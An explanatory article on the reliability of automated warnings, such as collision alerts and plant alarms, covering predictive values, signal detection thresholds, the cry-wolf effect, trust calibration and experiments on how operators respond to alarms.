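# Warning-system reliability and operator trust in automated alerts

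## What alerts get wrong, and how people respond to them

An automated alert is a signal from a machine that a dangerous condition may exist. Cars give alerts when a collision looks likely, hospital monitors when a patient's heart rhythm changes, and air traffic control computers when two aircraft are converging. Writers on the subject mostly use "alert", "alarm" and "warning" interchangeably, and call the person who receives one the operator. All such systems miss some dangers and sound in some safe situations, and operators who experience these errors change how they respond to later alerts and to the absence of an alert. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have investigated this change since at least the 1980s.

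Forward collision warning in cars, for example, uses radar or a camera to track the road ahead and alerts the driver with a sound, light or vibration when a crash with the vehicle in front looks possible. It does not brake the car; automatic emergency braking does that, and acts later. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (2022) explains that a warning has to come early enough for the driver to notice it and brake. In one US government test, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane, revealing a stopped car, and the alert comes 2.1 seconds before the collision would happen. A US standard adopted in May 2024 requires these warnings on all new light vehicles, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply,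 but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left both the date and the final form of the rule uncertain.

### Four outcomes and two fractions

When there is a danger, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no danger, an alert is a false alarm and silence is correct. The table gives invented counts of these four outcomes for a system that has judged 1,000 occasions.

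| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 855 correct silences | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An engineer reads this table by columns. The system caught 45 of 50 dangers, a hit rate of 90% and a miss rate of 10%, and it sounded on 95 of 950 safe occasions, a false alarm rate of 10%. The driver starts from the rows, hearing either an alert or silence and having to decide whether to believe it. That decision depends on the fraction of alerts that signal real danger and the fraction of silent occasions that are safe.

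Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 45 / 140 ≈ 0.32

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct:

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses) = 855 / 860 ≈ 0.99

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can estimate a system's positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV) fairly well from experience, but not its hit rate or false alarm rate. PPV is how often an alarm means there is a danger, and NPV is how often the absence of an alarm means there is none. Both depend on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs, so the same sensor can have a high PPV in one place and a low one in another.

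### False alarms and nuisance alerts

The table works only if someone can say which occasions were dangerous. Suppose the car ahead slows to turn into a driveway. The gap closes fast enough to cross the alert threshold (the amount of evidence the system requires before it sounds), and the warning goes off as designed. The driver has seen the turn signal and knows the other car will be gone in a second. This is a nuisance alert, which is correct by the system's rules but no use to the person who hears it. If the warning instead sounds on an empty road because the radar has picked up a metal sign, it is a false alarm.

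Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007), distinguish false alarms from unnecessary alarms by how the driver perceives them. False alarms are random activations that the driver cannot interpret. Unnecessary alarms occur in situations that the algorithm classes as hazardous and the driver does not. There is good reason to expect drivers to react differently to the two. A false alarm teaches the driver only that the system goes off for no apparent reason. After an unnecessary alarm, the driver can see what triggered it and has some evidence that the sensor would detect a real hazard of the same kind. But unnecessary alarms still interrupt, and a driver who gets several on every trip may stop looking up when they sound.

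Researchers classify unwanted alerts differently, which makes published rates hard to compare. *Evaluating the Associations* uses "nuisance" for alerts where a video analyst could see nothing that the driver should attend to, but Lees and Lee would call most of those false alarms. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones's master's thesis on collision warnings, groups sensor errors with hazards that have already passed and calls both kinds of alert "unnecessary". The choice of definition also affects PPV. If an engineer scored the table by the system's own rules, and 30 of the 45 hits were for turning cars that the driver had already seen, only 15 of the 140 alerts, or about 11%, were useful to the driver.

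### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is acting as an alert directs when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions of one's own while the system is silent. Meyer (2001) suggested these separate terms in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students used a warning indicator in a simulated production task. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), using the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an aircraft engine. A pilot who acts to clear the ice when the warning comes on is complying, while one who never checks for ice because the warning is off is relying.

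The right amount of compliance or reliance depends on the stakes. Suppose a needless response does 1 unit of harm, ignoring a real danger does 50, and responding always prevents that harm. Responding is then better whenever 50 × PPV is greater than 1 − PPV, which means any PPV above 1/51, or about 2%. The alerts in the table have a PPV of 32%, so they would all deserve a response, even though about two in three are false. The right amount of reliance depends in the same way on NPV, and also on the effort of keeping watch, which is small for a driver whose eyes are already on the road and large for someone monitoring a wall of instruments. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler note in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012) that a purely rational operator's compliance would depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV, but whether people actually keep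 the two separate is disputed.

Reliance and compliance can each be too high or too low. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes over-reliance as taking silence to mean that all is well and ceasing to monitor for long periods, so nobody is watching when the system misses a danger. It describes over-compliance as accepting every alert without confirming it. For example, a driver who brakes hard at each beep on a busy motorway endangers the car behind. Operators who comply too little leave real dangers unanswered. Those who rely on the system too little double-check everything, so it saves them no effort.

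Besides obeying or ignoring an alert, many operators can check whether it is correct. A driver, for example, can glance at the road. Manzey and colleagues give remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as cases where the operator has nothing to check against and must decide from the alert alone. Checking also takes time, which the alert was often meant to save.

Compliance is also hard to measure, because a driver who brakes after a beep might have braked without it. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore compare people's readiness to report a danger when the alert is on with their readiness when they have no alerting system. If the two are the same, people are not complying with the alert, however often they agree with it.

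### Trust

Meyer's 2001 paper presents compliance and reliance as two dimensions of trust. Much of the later literature follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) in separating trust from both. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their model, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for ratings, which are weak evidence of what those people will do when the alarm sounds. Drnec and colleagues argue that anyone who wants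 to predict behaviour should study the behaviour, and the decision just before it, instead of trust.

(Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly than Meyer, for any use of automation. Their argument carries over to the narrower sense.)

They argue that trust should match what the system can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's abilities, leads to misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's abilities. It leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

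Trust in alerts also varies in resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in the system's ability. It is poor if the PPV of a warning rises from 30% to 90% and the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function and moment. A driver with highly specific trust could believe the system's warnings but doubt that the road is clear when it is silent, or discount the whole system in heavy rain and rely on it again when the weather clears.

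Lee and See also divide the information that people base their trust on into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Nuisance alerts and false alarms give a driver the same information about performance, since neither helps, but only a nuisance alert gives information about process, by showing the driver what the sensor responds to.

### The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue

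The cry-wolf effect, the best-known form of too little compliance, is a slower or less frequent response to alerts, including true ones, caused by earlier false alarms. It is named after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours ignored his one true call after a run of false ones. The term in this field goes back to *Cry Wolf*, a book on the psychology of false alarms in which Breznitz (1984) also considers whether explaining the causes of past false alarms can restore a warning system's credibility. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, look for two signs of the effect: true alerts that get no response, and delayed responses to all alerts.

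A slow or missing response is a cry-wolf effect only if earlier false alarms caused it. An operator may be slow because another task is more urgent, or may not react because they noticed the danger before the alert and have already dealt with it. In a log of alerts and responses, both cases can look identical to a cry-wolf effect.

Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alerts after exposure to very many of them, whether false or merely useless. A nurse whose monitors sound hundreds of times in a shift may stop reacting even if every alarm correctly reports a reading outside its limits. Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect usually occur together, since a system with many false alarms also has many alarms overall. More accurate sensors should help with the cry-wolf effect, but they would do little for the nurse, who needs fewer alarms.

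### Why designers accept false alarms

Many warning systems sound very readily. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, trace this to the fail-safe approach of safety engineering, which tries above all to minimise missed events. Designers set thresholds very low, so the system sounds at the slightest deviation from normal. Timing also contributes to unnecessary alerts in collision warning. Jones describes how an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but more often turns out to have been unnecessary.

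With the stakes used above, the policy is defensible on paper. Suppose the sensor's readings in safe and dangerous situations follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a standard textbook assumption. Lowering the threshold of the system in the table until it catches 49 of the 50 dangers then raises false alarms from 95 to about 290. Four fewer misses reduce the total loss by 200 units, and 195 more false alarms add 195, so the change is barely worthwhile. PPV falls from 32% to 14%, still far above the 2% at which a response is worthwhile.

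But this calculation assumes that the operator keeps responding to every alert. If the extra false alarms lead the operator to ignore one alert in ten, true and false alike, the operator acts on about 44 dangers, fewer than the 45 that the stricter setting would have caught. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on how people react to it. *Crash Warning System Interfaces* (Campbell, Richard and colleagues, 2007), written for the US road safety agency, advises designers to omit an early cautionary stage if its false alarms significantly reduce drivers' trust.

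### Kinds of evidence

Theory like that above can show what a calculating operator should do and which quantities must rise or fall together, but controlled experiments are needed to measure how far real operators depart from it. The experimenter sets the PPV and NPV and assigns people to them at random, so a difference in behaviour can be attributed to the difference in the alerts. This control requires artificial tasks. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, volunteers searched blurred pictures for the digit 3, which was present half the time, and lost ten points for a wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, dangers are mostly much rarer and the penalties are worse.

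Driving simulators keep much of the experimental control and give people a familiar task, with hazards that require braking or steering. But nobody can be hurt in one, and a short session has to include emergencies that many drivers meet only once in decades.

Records of deployed systems show what people did when the stakes were real. But false alarm rates in these records aren't randomly assigned, so a site with more false alarms may also have heavier traffic or fewer staff. Someone also has to decide afterwards which alerts were true. For *Evaluating the Associations*, analysts classified about 2,000 collision warnings from fifteen-second video clips, usually with only one analyst per warning.

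An accident investigation examines one event in much greater detail than any of these. Investigators can establish whether an alert sounded, who heard it, and what those people had learned to expect from earlier alerts. Their findings can show that disregarded alerts contributed to a particular disaster, but not how often operators disregarded the same alerts and nothing happened, because investigators only examine cases where something went wrong.

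## Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

In the hypothetical table of 1,000 occasions above, danger was present one time in twenty, and two out of three alerts were false. Most dangers that people build alarms for are far rarer. As a danger becomes rarer, a smaller share of alerts are true, even if the sensor is equally accurate. A sensor has to be extremely accurate to make up for this.

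### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard model of how a person or device decides from uncertain evidence whether something is there. According to Hansman's MIT lecture notes, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, engineers first developed it to set thresholds for radar, and it later became the basis of alerting theory. The theory reduces whatever the system measures to one number, the strength of the evidence for danger. In a collision warning, this might be how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing relative to its length. The number varies from one occasion to the next, but its average is higher when there is danger. The distributions for safe and dangerous occasions overlap, because a car slowing to turn off the road can look much like one that is about to be hit.

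The system alerts whenever the number exceeds the threshold. The hit rate is the part of the danger distribution that lies above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the part of the safe distribution that does. In the simplest version of the theory, which Douer and Meyer (2019) use in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, both distributions are bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A system with a d′ of 0 cannot tell danger from safety at all. If the threshold lies t standard deviations above the safe average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

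hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

The table shows how one very good sensor, with a d′ of 4.65, performs at four thresholds over a million occasions, 1,000 of them dangerous.

| Threshold (t) | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Misses | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 99.9% | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 99% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 94% | 59 | 999 | 49% |
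| 3.72 | 0.01% | 82% | 175 | 100 | 89% |

Raising the threshold always reduces false alarms but increases misses, however the evidence is distributed. Only a higher d′, from a better sensor or algorithm, can reduce both. The exact figures depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where real evidence may be distributed quite differently.

Signal detection theory measures accuracy separately from bias, the readiness to say yes, and its measures apply equally to a machine, a person or the two together. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) lists these among the theory's advantages, but notes as a limitation that it sorts every occasion into either signal or noise. A car that passes another with a metre to spare does not fit easily into either category. The paper's fuzzy version lets an occasion count as dangerous to some degree.

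### From error rates to the share of true alarms

Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Dangers that set off an alert make up a fraction p × H of all occasions, and safe occasions that set one off make up (1 − p) × F. The share of alerts that are true is therefore:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, the second row of the table, it gives:

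PPV = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

If one occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that classifies 99% of dangerous occasions and 99% of safe ones correctly is wrong in 91% of its alerts. For every 1,000 occasions, it raises about ten false alerts from the 999 safe ones and about one correct alert from the dangerous one.

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of danger by H/F, which here is 99. The odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 10. For half the alerts to be true, H/F would have to be 999, so the false alarm rate would have to be about as small as the base rate. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises PPV to about 50%. Doing so without losing hits would require a sensor with a d′ of about 5.4. Tightening the threshold on the existing sensor gives nearly the same PPV, but misses rise from 10 to 59.

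The system's silences are far more reliable than its alerts. At the same setting, a danger is present during only about one silence in 99,000. Manzey and colleagues point out that as the base rate falls, the share of alerts that are correct (PPV) falls and the share of silences that are correct (NPV) rises. A good system for a rare danger therefore gives mostly false alerts, while its silences are almost always right.

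A low base rate alone can make most of a detector's alarms false. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, simulated a single weak detector for a chemical plant, with a d′ of 1.09, a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.40. They varied only how often the product was faulty. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.1 when 5% of containers were faulty and about 0.9 when 80% were.

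The rarity of real threats helps explain why a system can do well in testing and disappoint in use. Cazares's *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* discusses air cargo screeners and detectors of improvised bombs that performed well in tests but lost their operators' confidence because they gave so many false alarms. Suppose half the items in a test contain a threat. The 99% system would then have a PPV of 99%. If one item in 1,000 contains a threat after deployment, its PPV falls to 9%, even though its hit rate and false alarm rate are the same.

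Stricter thresholds do not necessarily solve the problem of false alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of alarms that are true.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the argument to cars. By then, cheap, reliable radars and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions, had made warning systems for ordinary drivers look practical. They accepted that such a system could combine a high hit rate with a low false alarm rate, but argued that only a small proportion of its alarms would signal real impending collisions, because collisions are so rare. They added that experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings.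 For example, if one approach to another car in 100,000 would end in a crash, only about 1% of the alarms from a system with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.001 would be correct.

If every situation that calls for hard braking counted as a danger, not only crashes, the base rate would be higher, and so would the PPV. A false alarm rate also means little unless its unit is stated. A radar that makes ten judgements a second has many more safe occasions than one that makes a single judgement per approach, so the same number of false alarms gives a much lower rate. PPV avoids this problem because it is calculated only from alerts.

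### When an alert deserves a response

The earlier example, in which any PPV above about 2% justified a response, is one case of a general rule. Let C be the cost of a needless response and B the net benefit of responding to a real danger, compared with ignoring it. An operator who knows nothing except that the alert has sounded gains B with probability PPV and loses C with probability 1 − PPV. Responding is worthwhile when:

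PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

which rearranges to:

PPV > C / (C + B)

When an alert has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 9%, meaning that 9% of alerts are correct, ignoring it is the better choice only if the benefit of responding to a real danger is less than about ten times the loss from responding to a false alarm. For a driver who can respond by lifting a foot from the accelerator, the benefit is thousands of times the loss, so responding is worthwhile even at a PPV of 1%.

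Some responses can do harm, though. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine during take-off creates an emergency. Hansman's lecture notes cite engine fire alerts on airliners, which designers suppress during take-off because a false alarm would be so dangerous then. C is higher during take-off than in cruise, so a response needs a higher PPV to be justified, even though the fire sensor is no less accurate.

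Under the rule, the best response is the same for every alert of the same kind, so a rational operator with no other information responds to all of them or to none, which researchers call extreme responding. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, participants gained two points for treating a container correctly and lost two for treating it wrongly, so B and C were both four points and the dividing line was a PPV of 0.5. A participant who considered only the points should have repaired every container that set off an alarm when the PPV was 0.7 or 0.9, and none when it was 0.1 or 0.3.

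### Competing tasks, checks and the operator's own evidence

Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had a second job, ordering chemicals, which earned 1.5 points per correct order. Any time they spent on alarms left less time for ordering. A nurse with several patients or a pilot on final approach also has to set other work aside to respond, so C, what is lost by responding, includes that work and can change from minute to minute. An alert that deserves a response when the operator is idle may not deserve one when the operator is busy.

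Suppose an operator can check an alert before acting, and the check always reveals the truth and leaves enough time to respond. Let PPV be the share of alerts that are true, B the benefit of responding to a true alert, C the loss from a needless response, and K the loss from checking. Checking first then has an expected value of PPV × B − K. This is better than responding immediately if K is less than (1 − PPV) × C, and better than ignoring the alert if K is less than PPV × B. At a PPV of 9%, with B at 50 and C at 1, the two limits are 0.91 and 4.5, so checking is the best option whenever K is less than about nine-tenths of C. For a driver, a glance is usually much less disruptive than hard braking, so a low PPV is a better reason to look up than to ignore the alarm. The argument is weaker when danger is close, because the time spent checking reduces B.

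The operator may have evidence already. Douer and Meyer treat the person and the alerting system as two detectors, each with its own sensitivity and threshold. In the notation used here, their formula for the operator's best threshold is:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

β is a likelihood ratio. It states how many times more probable the operator's own observations must be under danger than under safety before a response is worthwhile. After an alert, the operator replaces p with the PPV; after silence, with 1 − NPV.

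With B at 50 and C at 1, as before, an operator without an alerting system should respond if what they see is at least 20 times as probable under danger as under safety. After an alert from the 99% system, this threshold falls to 0.2, so the operator should respond unless what they see is more than five times as probable under safety. After silence, the threshold rises to almost 2,000. An alert with a PPV of 9% should thus lower the threshold about a hundredfold compared with having no system. The simple rule, PPV > C / (C + B), covers only the case in which the operator's own observations favour neither danger nor safety.

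With such observations, it can be rational to respond to some alerts and ignore others. A driver who ignores a warning because the road is plainly clear has better evidence than the radar. These figures also assume that the person and the sensor make independent errors. If heavy rain misleads both, an alert gives the driver less new evidence.

A two-state alarm also sounds the same whether the evidence barely passed the threshold or was overwhelming, although an alert based on overwhelming evidence is much more likely to be true. Likelihood alarms use several levels to show some of this difference.

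### Why earlier alerts are more often unnecessary

A collision alert is a forecast of something that the alert itself is meant to prevent, which makes it hard to say whether any particular one was correct. In 1996 James Kuchar, an engineer at MIT, published a method for dealing with this by comparing two futures that start from the same moment, one with an alert and one without. Yang (2003), in *Development of a Performance-based Approach for Collision Avoidance and Mitigation*, gives the two definitions:

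P(successful alert) = 1 − P(collision if the system alerts now)

P(unnecessary alert) = 1 − P(collision if it stays silent)

To estimate these probabilities, Yang simulated the encounter many times on a computer, randomly varying factors such as the driver's response time and braking. Repeating this for each point at which the system could sound an alert gives a series of probability pairs. Kuchar named the plot of these pairs the system operating characteristic curve, with successful alerts on the vertical axis and unnecessary ones on the horizontal. It resembles the older receiver operating characteristic curve of signal detection theory, which plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves. Unlike the false alarm rate, the probability that an alert is unnecessary corresponds to 1 − PPV for alerts given at that point, so Kuchar's curve shows something much closer to what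 the operator experiences.

Timing matters, as this example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 1,000 encounters come within five seconds of a possible collision. In most of them, a driver brakes or the other car turns off, and only 50 come within two seconds. Of those 50, 20 would end in a crash without an alert.

| | Alert at 5 seconds | Alert at 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts given | 1,000 | 50 |
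| Crashes that still happen | 1 | 8 |
| Crashes prevented | 19 | 12 |
| Unnecessary alerts | 980 (98%) | 30 (60%) |
| Successful alerts | 999 (99.9%) | 42 (84%) |

An unnecessary alert also counts as successful, since no crash follows. The early alert is therefore near the top right corner of the plot, and the late alert is lower and further left. The ideal is the top left corner, where every alert is both needed and effective. On the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, a crash is just as likely with the alert as without it. Below the diagonal, the alert causes crashes, for example by distracting the driver during a difficult manoeuvre.

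Jones gives two reasons why distance makes unnecessary alerts more common. Sensors locate objects less precisely at long range, so a roadside object may seem to be in the driver's lane. The situation also has more time to change before the car reaches the object. A car going round a bend points for a fraction of a second at whatever stands beside the road, and a simple algorithm that projects its path straight ahead will predict a crash. Even perfect measurement would not prevent such errors, because the sensor cannot measure what another driver is going to do.

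*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) uses a simplified model of rear-end collisions. In the model, the key factor in the alerting system's performance was uncertainty about how quickly the driver would respond, while the sensor errors Kuchar expected in practice made little difference. If the model is right, quicker and more consistent driver responses would help more than better radar.

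Jones calculates that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour towards a stopped object needs an alert about 3.2 seconds before the collision if the driver responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard. The alert must come 4.8 seconds before the collision if the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, and 7.2 seconds before if the driver takes 6. Distrust can slow responses, because a sceptical driver looks for the hazard before braking. Unnecessary alerts therefore make drivers slower, slower drivers need earlier alerts, and a larger share of early alerts are unnecessary. Jones warns that a system's ROC curve is therefore not fixed, and that it moves towards the diagonal, which represents chance performance, if the system annoys drivers enough that they ignore it.

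A designer who can assign a numerical harm to both errors chooses the point where the slope of the curve equals the harm of an unnecessary alert divided by the harm of a missed detection. If a missed detection is vastly more harmful, the best point is where the curve is almost flat, which means alerting very early. Yang suggests that a system that calculates the probabilities while the car is moving could alert when the chance of success has fallen below 95% and the chance that the alert is unnecessary is below 40%.

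A system can also benefit from waiting, because if it stays silent now it can still alert a second later. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) describes an MIT design for aircraft landing on parallel runways. The design delays the alert as long as the chance of a collision during the escape manoeuvre stays below 1 in 1,000. This keeps an escape available, but the designer loses direct control over false alarms, because the escape can become risky even when the aircraft were never going to collide. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, a later thesis by Winder and Kuchar, includes the option of alerting later in the decision itself.

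Winder and Kuchar also note that once a pilot obeys an alert and turns away, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the pilot may wrongly conclude that a necessary alert was false. They call an alert, or a silence, "perceived incorrect" if the operator believes the system should have decided differently, and they attribute loss of confidence to an accumulation of such cases. Operators are guided by the positive predictive value they have experienced, which may be lower than the true value because successfully avoiding a danger can make a necessary alert look false.

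### Setting the threshold for machine and person together

Designers usually choose the alert threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this threshold does not give the best performance for the machine and its operator together. They considered flight decks, power plant control rooms and automated factories, where an alert prompts the operator to examine the data and confirm or reject the machine's decision. In their model, the operator and the machine receive information from noisy, partly correlated sources. Overall performance depended heavily on how the machine's threshold interacted with the operator's monitoring strategy.

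A simple calculation, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of the four thresholds for the earlier sensor with a d′ of 4.65, working alone, is the one with a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 990 of the 1,000 dangers. But it also produces 10,980 alerts in total. If a person must check each alert before anything is done, and has time for only 5,000 checks, the person checks fewer than half of them and finds about 450 of the dangers. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the machine catches only 941 dangers, but it gives just 1,940 alerts, so the person can check them all and finds all 941. Raising the threshold again, to a false alarm rate of 0.01%, reduces the total to 825, because the machine misses more dangers and the person already had time to check every alert.

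The best threshold therefore depends on how much work the operator can do. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the machine to the operator's workload. They also found that the operator and machine together may be limited to a narrow range of hit and false alarm rates, so a designer may not be able to get every balance the machine could achieve alone.

### Predictions for experiments

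If operators follow the rational rule, the hit rate and false alarm rate should affect their responses only through PPV. A change in the base rate should therefore alter their behaviour as much as a change in the detector that has the same effect on PPV. As PPV falls past C / (C + B), operators should switch abruptly from responding to every alert to responding to none, but in laboratory studies people often respond to some of them. Manzey and colleagues also expected people to check alerts most often at a PPV of 0.5, because uncertainty is greatest there. The formulas above give the same result if B equals C. If the danger would do much more harm than a needless response, checking should be most useful at a far lower PPV.

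If compliance depends only on positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance only on negative predictive value (NPV), extra false alarms should make people slower to act on alerts without making them watch more closely during silence. Extra misses should make them watch more closely during silence without slowing their response to alerts. Wickens and Colcombe tested predictions of this kind in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, using student pilots who had to control a simulated flight while watching for traffic. Pilots who stop relying on silence have to take attention away from flying to watch for traffic, so their flight control should get worse.

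*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that when operators have evidence of their own, they adjust their readiness to report a danger in the right direction after an alert, but too little.

These formulas do not include trust. If operators only weigh the PPV they perceive against the stakes, then asking how much they trust the system should not improve predictions of their responses once their perceived PPV is known. Trust ratings should improve those predictions if distrust makes operators ignore alerts that the stakes would justify answering.

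## Laboratory experiments on how response falls with reliability

To test whether people switch from answering every alarm to answering none as the PPV falls, experimenters give volunteers a demanding main task, such as keeping a moving marker on target, and sound alarms while they work. They set the PPV by deciding in advance what share of the alarms will be true. Answering an alarm takes time from the main task, and volunteers usually earn or lose points on both the alarms and the task. The experimenters measure how often and how quickly volunteers answer.

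### Response times

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly volunteers responded to warnings while doing a background tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. Response times were short when the PPV was high and mostly long when it was low. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and most were slow at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

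At middle to low PPVs, response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. An average hides this pattern. For example, if half the responses take one second and half take five, the average is three seconds, even though no response takes three seconds. At these PPVs, people seem either to have treated a warning as urgent or to have left it until the tracking task allowed.

Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they had set, so responding slowly to a doubtful warning was sensible in this experiment. A larger bonus for speed or a heavier penalty for poor tracking should move the change to a different PPV, so 0.39 is not a general limit below which alarms stop working.

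### Matching the response rate to the PPV

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates do a difficult coordination task while alarms with a PPV of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 went off. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with a cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

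Matching gives worse results than answering all or none when both errors cost the same. If a person answers a fraction r of alarms and cannot tell true from false, then:

share of correct decisions = PPV × r + (1 − PPV) × (1 − r)

At a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.75, a person who matches their response rate to the PPV answers 75% of the true alarms and ignores 25% of the false ones. They are correct 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they answered every alarm. At a PPV of 0.25, matching again gives 62.5%, compared with 75% for ignoring every alarm. Accuracy changes linearly with the response rate, so the best choice is always to answer every alarm or none, except at a PPV of 0.5, where every response rate gives 50%.

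Matching does far more harm when misses are worse than false alarms. With a PPV of 0.25, 25 of every 100 alarms are real and 75 are false. If, as before, a needless response does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real danger does 50, answering all 100 alarms does 75 units of harm. Matching does about 956, mostly because it leaves about 19 of the 25 real dangers unanswered.

People also match probabilities in tasks that don't involve alarms. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a general tendency to spread choices across options with different chances of reward, even when this lowers the total reward. They cite research that treats this tendency as an instinctive response that people can overrule.

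But answering only some alarms can be sensible, because responding interferes with the main task more at some moments than at others. Someone who answers whenever the main task is quiet will have a middling response rate. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, Bliss (1993) reports that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm both had modest effects on response rates. Some of the apparent matching could therefore have been a reaction to these conditions.

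### When the operator cannot check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants, using the simulated chemical plant described earlier, in which a red light marks a container as faulty and the operator decides whether to rework it. Five groups worked with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In one experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. They first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong. Because they knew the PPV, ignorance of it cannot explain their later responses.

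In the second of two 100-container blocks, the group with a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of alarms, while the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 answered almost all of them. The response rate rose sharply between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5 and below, the average response rate was close to the PPV, but the individual results show that most people were not matching their response rate to it. The table reconstructs these results from the published counts and statistical tests.

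| PPV | People | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% | Average rate of those who answered some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

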